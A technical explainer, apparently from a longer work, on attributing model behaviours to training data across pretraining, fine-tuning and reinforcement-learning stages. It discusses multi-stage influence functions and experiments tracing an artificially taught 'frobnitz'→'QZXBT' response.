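### When the two behaviours come from different stages

Even with full access, it is hard to compare examples from different stages of training, such as a pretraining document about locks and a preference pair that rewards refusing. Each stage has its own loss, and an example's influence score is a rate per unit of its weight in that loss.

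Influence scores from different training stages can be compared only after dividing each score by the number of examples over which its stage averaged the loss. Suppose a pretraining document has an influence of −50 on the response contrast and a preference pair has one of +0.5. If pretraining averaged its loss over a billion documents, removing this one would change the contrast by 50 divided by a billion, or 0.00000005. Removing the preference pair, one of 378,341, would change it by 0.5 divided by 378,341, or 0.0000013, about 26 times as much. The losses used to compute the scores must also match the ones used in training. If the developers averaged the loss over the 512 tokens of each document but the investigator sums it, every pretraining score will be 512 times too large.

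Later training can also undo part of a document's effect. Bao and colleagues' multi-stage influence function, which builds on a 2020 method by Hongge Chen and colleagues, estimates how much remains. Write *θ*₁ for the parameters after pretraining and *θ*₂ for those after fine-tuning, with *L*₁ and *L*₂ for the average losses and *H*₁ and *H*₂ for their Hessians. The method assumes that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model, as if it minimised

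*L*₂(*θ*) + (*α*/2)‖*θ* − *θ*₁‖²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇*L*₂(*θ*₂) + *α*(*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) = 0

If extra weight on a pretraining document *z* shifts *θ*₁ by a small amount *δ*₁, then *θ*₂ shifts by *δ*₂, where

(*H*₂ + *αI*) *δ*₂ = *α* *δ*₁

The ordinary influence formula gives *δ*₁ as −*H*₁⁻¹∇*ℓ*₁(*z*, *θ*₁) per unit of weight, where *ℓ*₁ is the pretraining loss on *z*. The influence on the fine-tuned model is therefore

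influence of *z* on *f* = −*α* ∇*f*(*θ*₂)ᵀ (*H*₂ + *αI*)⁻¹ *H*₁⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*₁(*z*, *θ*₁)

In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature *h*, a share *α*/(*h* + *α*) of the pretraining shift remains. If *α* is 0.0001, the whole shift remains where the fine-tuning loss is flat, half where *h* is 0.0001, and about 1% where *h* is 0.01. If fine-tuning strongly constrains refusals, a pretraining document could therefore keep its effect on the information about locks stored in the model but lose most of its effect on whether the model refuses.

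Bao and colleagues leave the factor *α* out of their formula. This doesn't affect how pretraining documents rank against each other, because the factor is the same for all of them. But they set *α* to at most 0.0001, so comparing their scores with scores for fine-tuning examples would overstate the influence of pretraining by a factor of at least 10,000. Even with *α* restored, the comparison would depend on an assumed value, because the developers didn't train with this penalty and *α* therefore has no true value. Differentiating through both stages would avoid the problem but take much more computation.

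To check the assumption, Bao and colleagues compared two pairs of pretrained and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original size. With *α* at 0.0001, the penalty would add less than 0.02 to the fine-tuning loss. The fine-tuned models therefore stayed close to the pretrained ones, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning behaved as if the penalty were there.

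They then asked the fine-tuned model BLOOMZ-560m factual questions and searched for sentences that state the answers. The multi-stage formula found these sentences better than keyword search or an influence function that used only the fine-tuned model, but only when the damping was small. At the largest damping they tried, the formula did about as well as gradients without curvature. They did not test the rankings by retraining.

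In another example, the chat model dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies come from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score says that they are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from Japan. The article is clearly relevant, but it contradicts the answer, so it is hard to see how it could have led the model to give that answer.

### When the model writes its own training data

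In reinforcement learning, removing a training example also changes what the model writes later. *A Snapshot of Influence*, by Hu and colleagues, therefore applied TracIn to one round of training at a time, during which the training records stayed fixed. It measured each record's influence on either the probability of a chosen action or a stand-in for the total reward.

In simple games, the records that most harmed learning tended to have inaccurate estimates of advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than average. Removing these records improved training. Filtering in every round made learning faster and increased the final reward, in standard tests and in a language model trained on human preferences.

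In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) asked whether attribution can find the responses that taught a behaviour over a longer training run, and released a set of tests called BehaviorTrace. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He introduced the link with ten supervised examples, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. In the first 200 steps, about half of the responses could receive a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

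The responses that received the bonus were the ones attribution needed to find. In a similar earlier set-up, removing such responses and retraining made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, depending on the seed. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

About 40% of the responses that the attribution methods selected had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well and beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. In GRPO, a group of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing to training. The bonus made rewards unequal, so the steps that included it tended to have larger gradients. Among the steps that changed the model during the bonus period, no method did much better than chance, because the analysis gave every response in a step the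 same gradient.

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response, using a checkpoint from step 100. Fluency, the probability the model assigned to a response, now identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods. By this stage, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so responses without it were improbable. The table gives the results after he corrected for fluency. The direction and size columns show how often a method ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the cosine between the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone and a target gradient from real responses.

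| Seed | Direction of the response's gradient | Size of the response's gradient | Alignment of the "QZXBT" tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 | 0.295 |

Neither direction nor size worked on all three seeds. For seed 1, generating new responses from the same checkpoint reduced the result for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is close to guessing, so a single run could have suggested either that direction works or that it doesn't. The test used newly generated responses because the training logs did not include the text of the ones used in training. A developer who doesn't save the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning can't trace a later refusal to those responses.

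Only the alignment of individual tokens held up on every seed. This result depended on taking the target from places where "QZXBT" occurred in real responses. When Nautiyal put the word at the start of a reply, the alignment was near zero or negative. The result is promising, but "QZXBT" is a single, distinctive token. A refusal can take many forms and is spread over a whole response, so it isn't clear which tokens an investigator should use.

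Hu and colleagues' positive results are compatible with these findings. Their method searches for records that help or harm learning in the current round, and a filter can improve training even if it misclassifies many individual records. Nautiyal included a simple baseline based on their approach, which found none of the responses that received the bonus because it searched only late training data and the bonus had ended by step 200. If early rounds of reinforcement learning taught a model to refuse requests like the burglary one, an explanation limited to the last round would also miss those early rounds.
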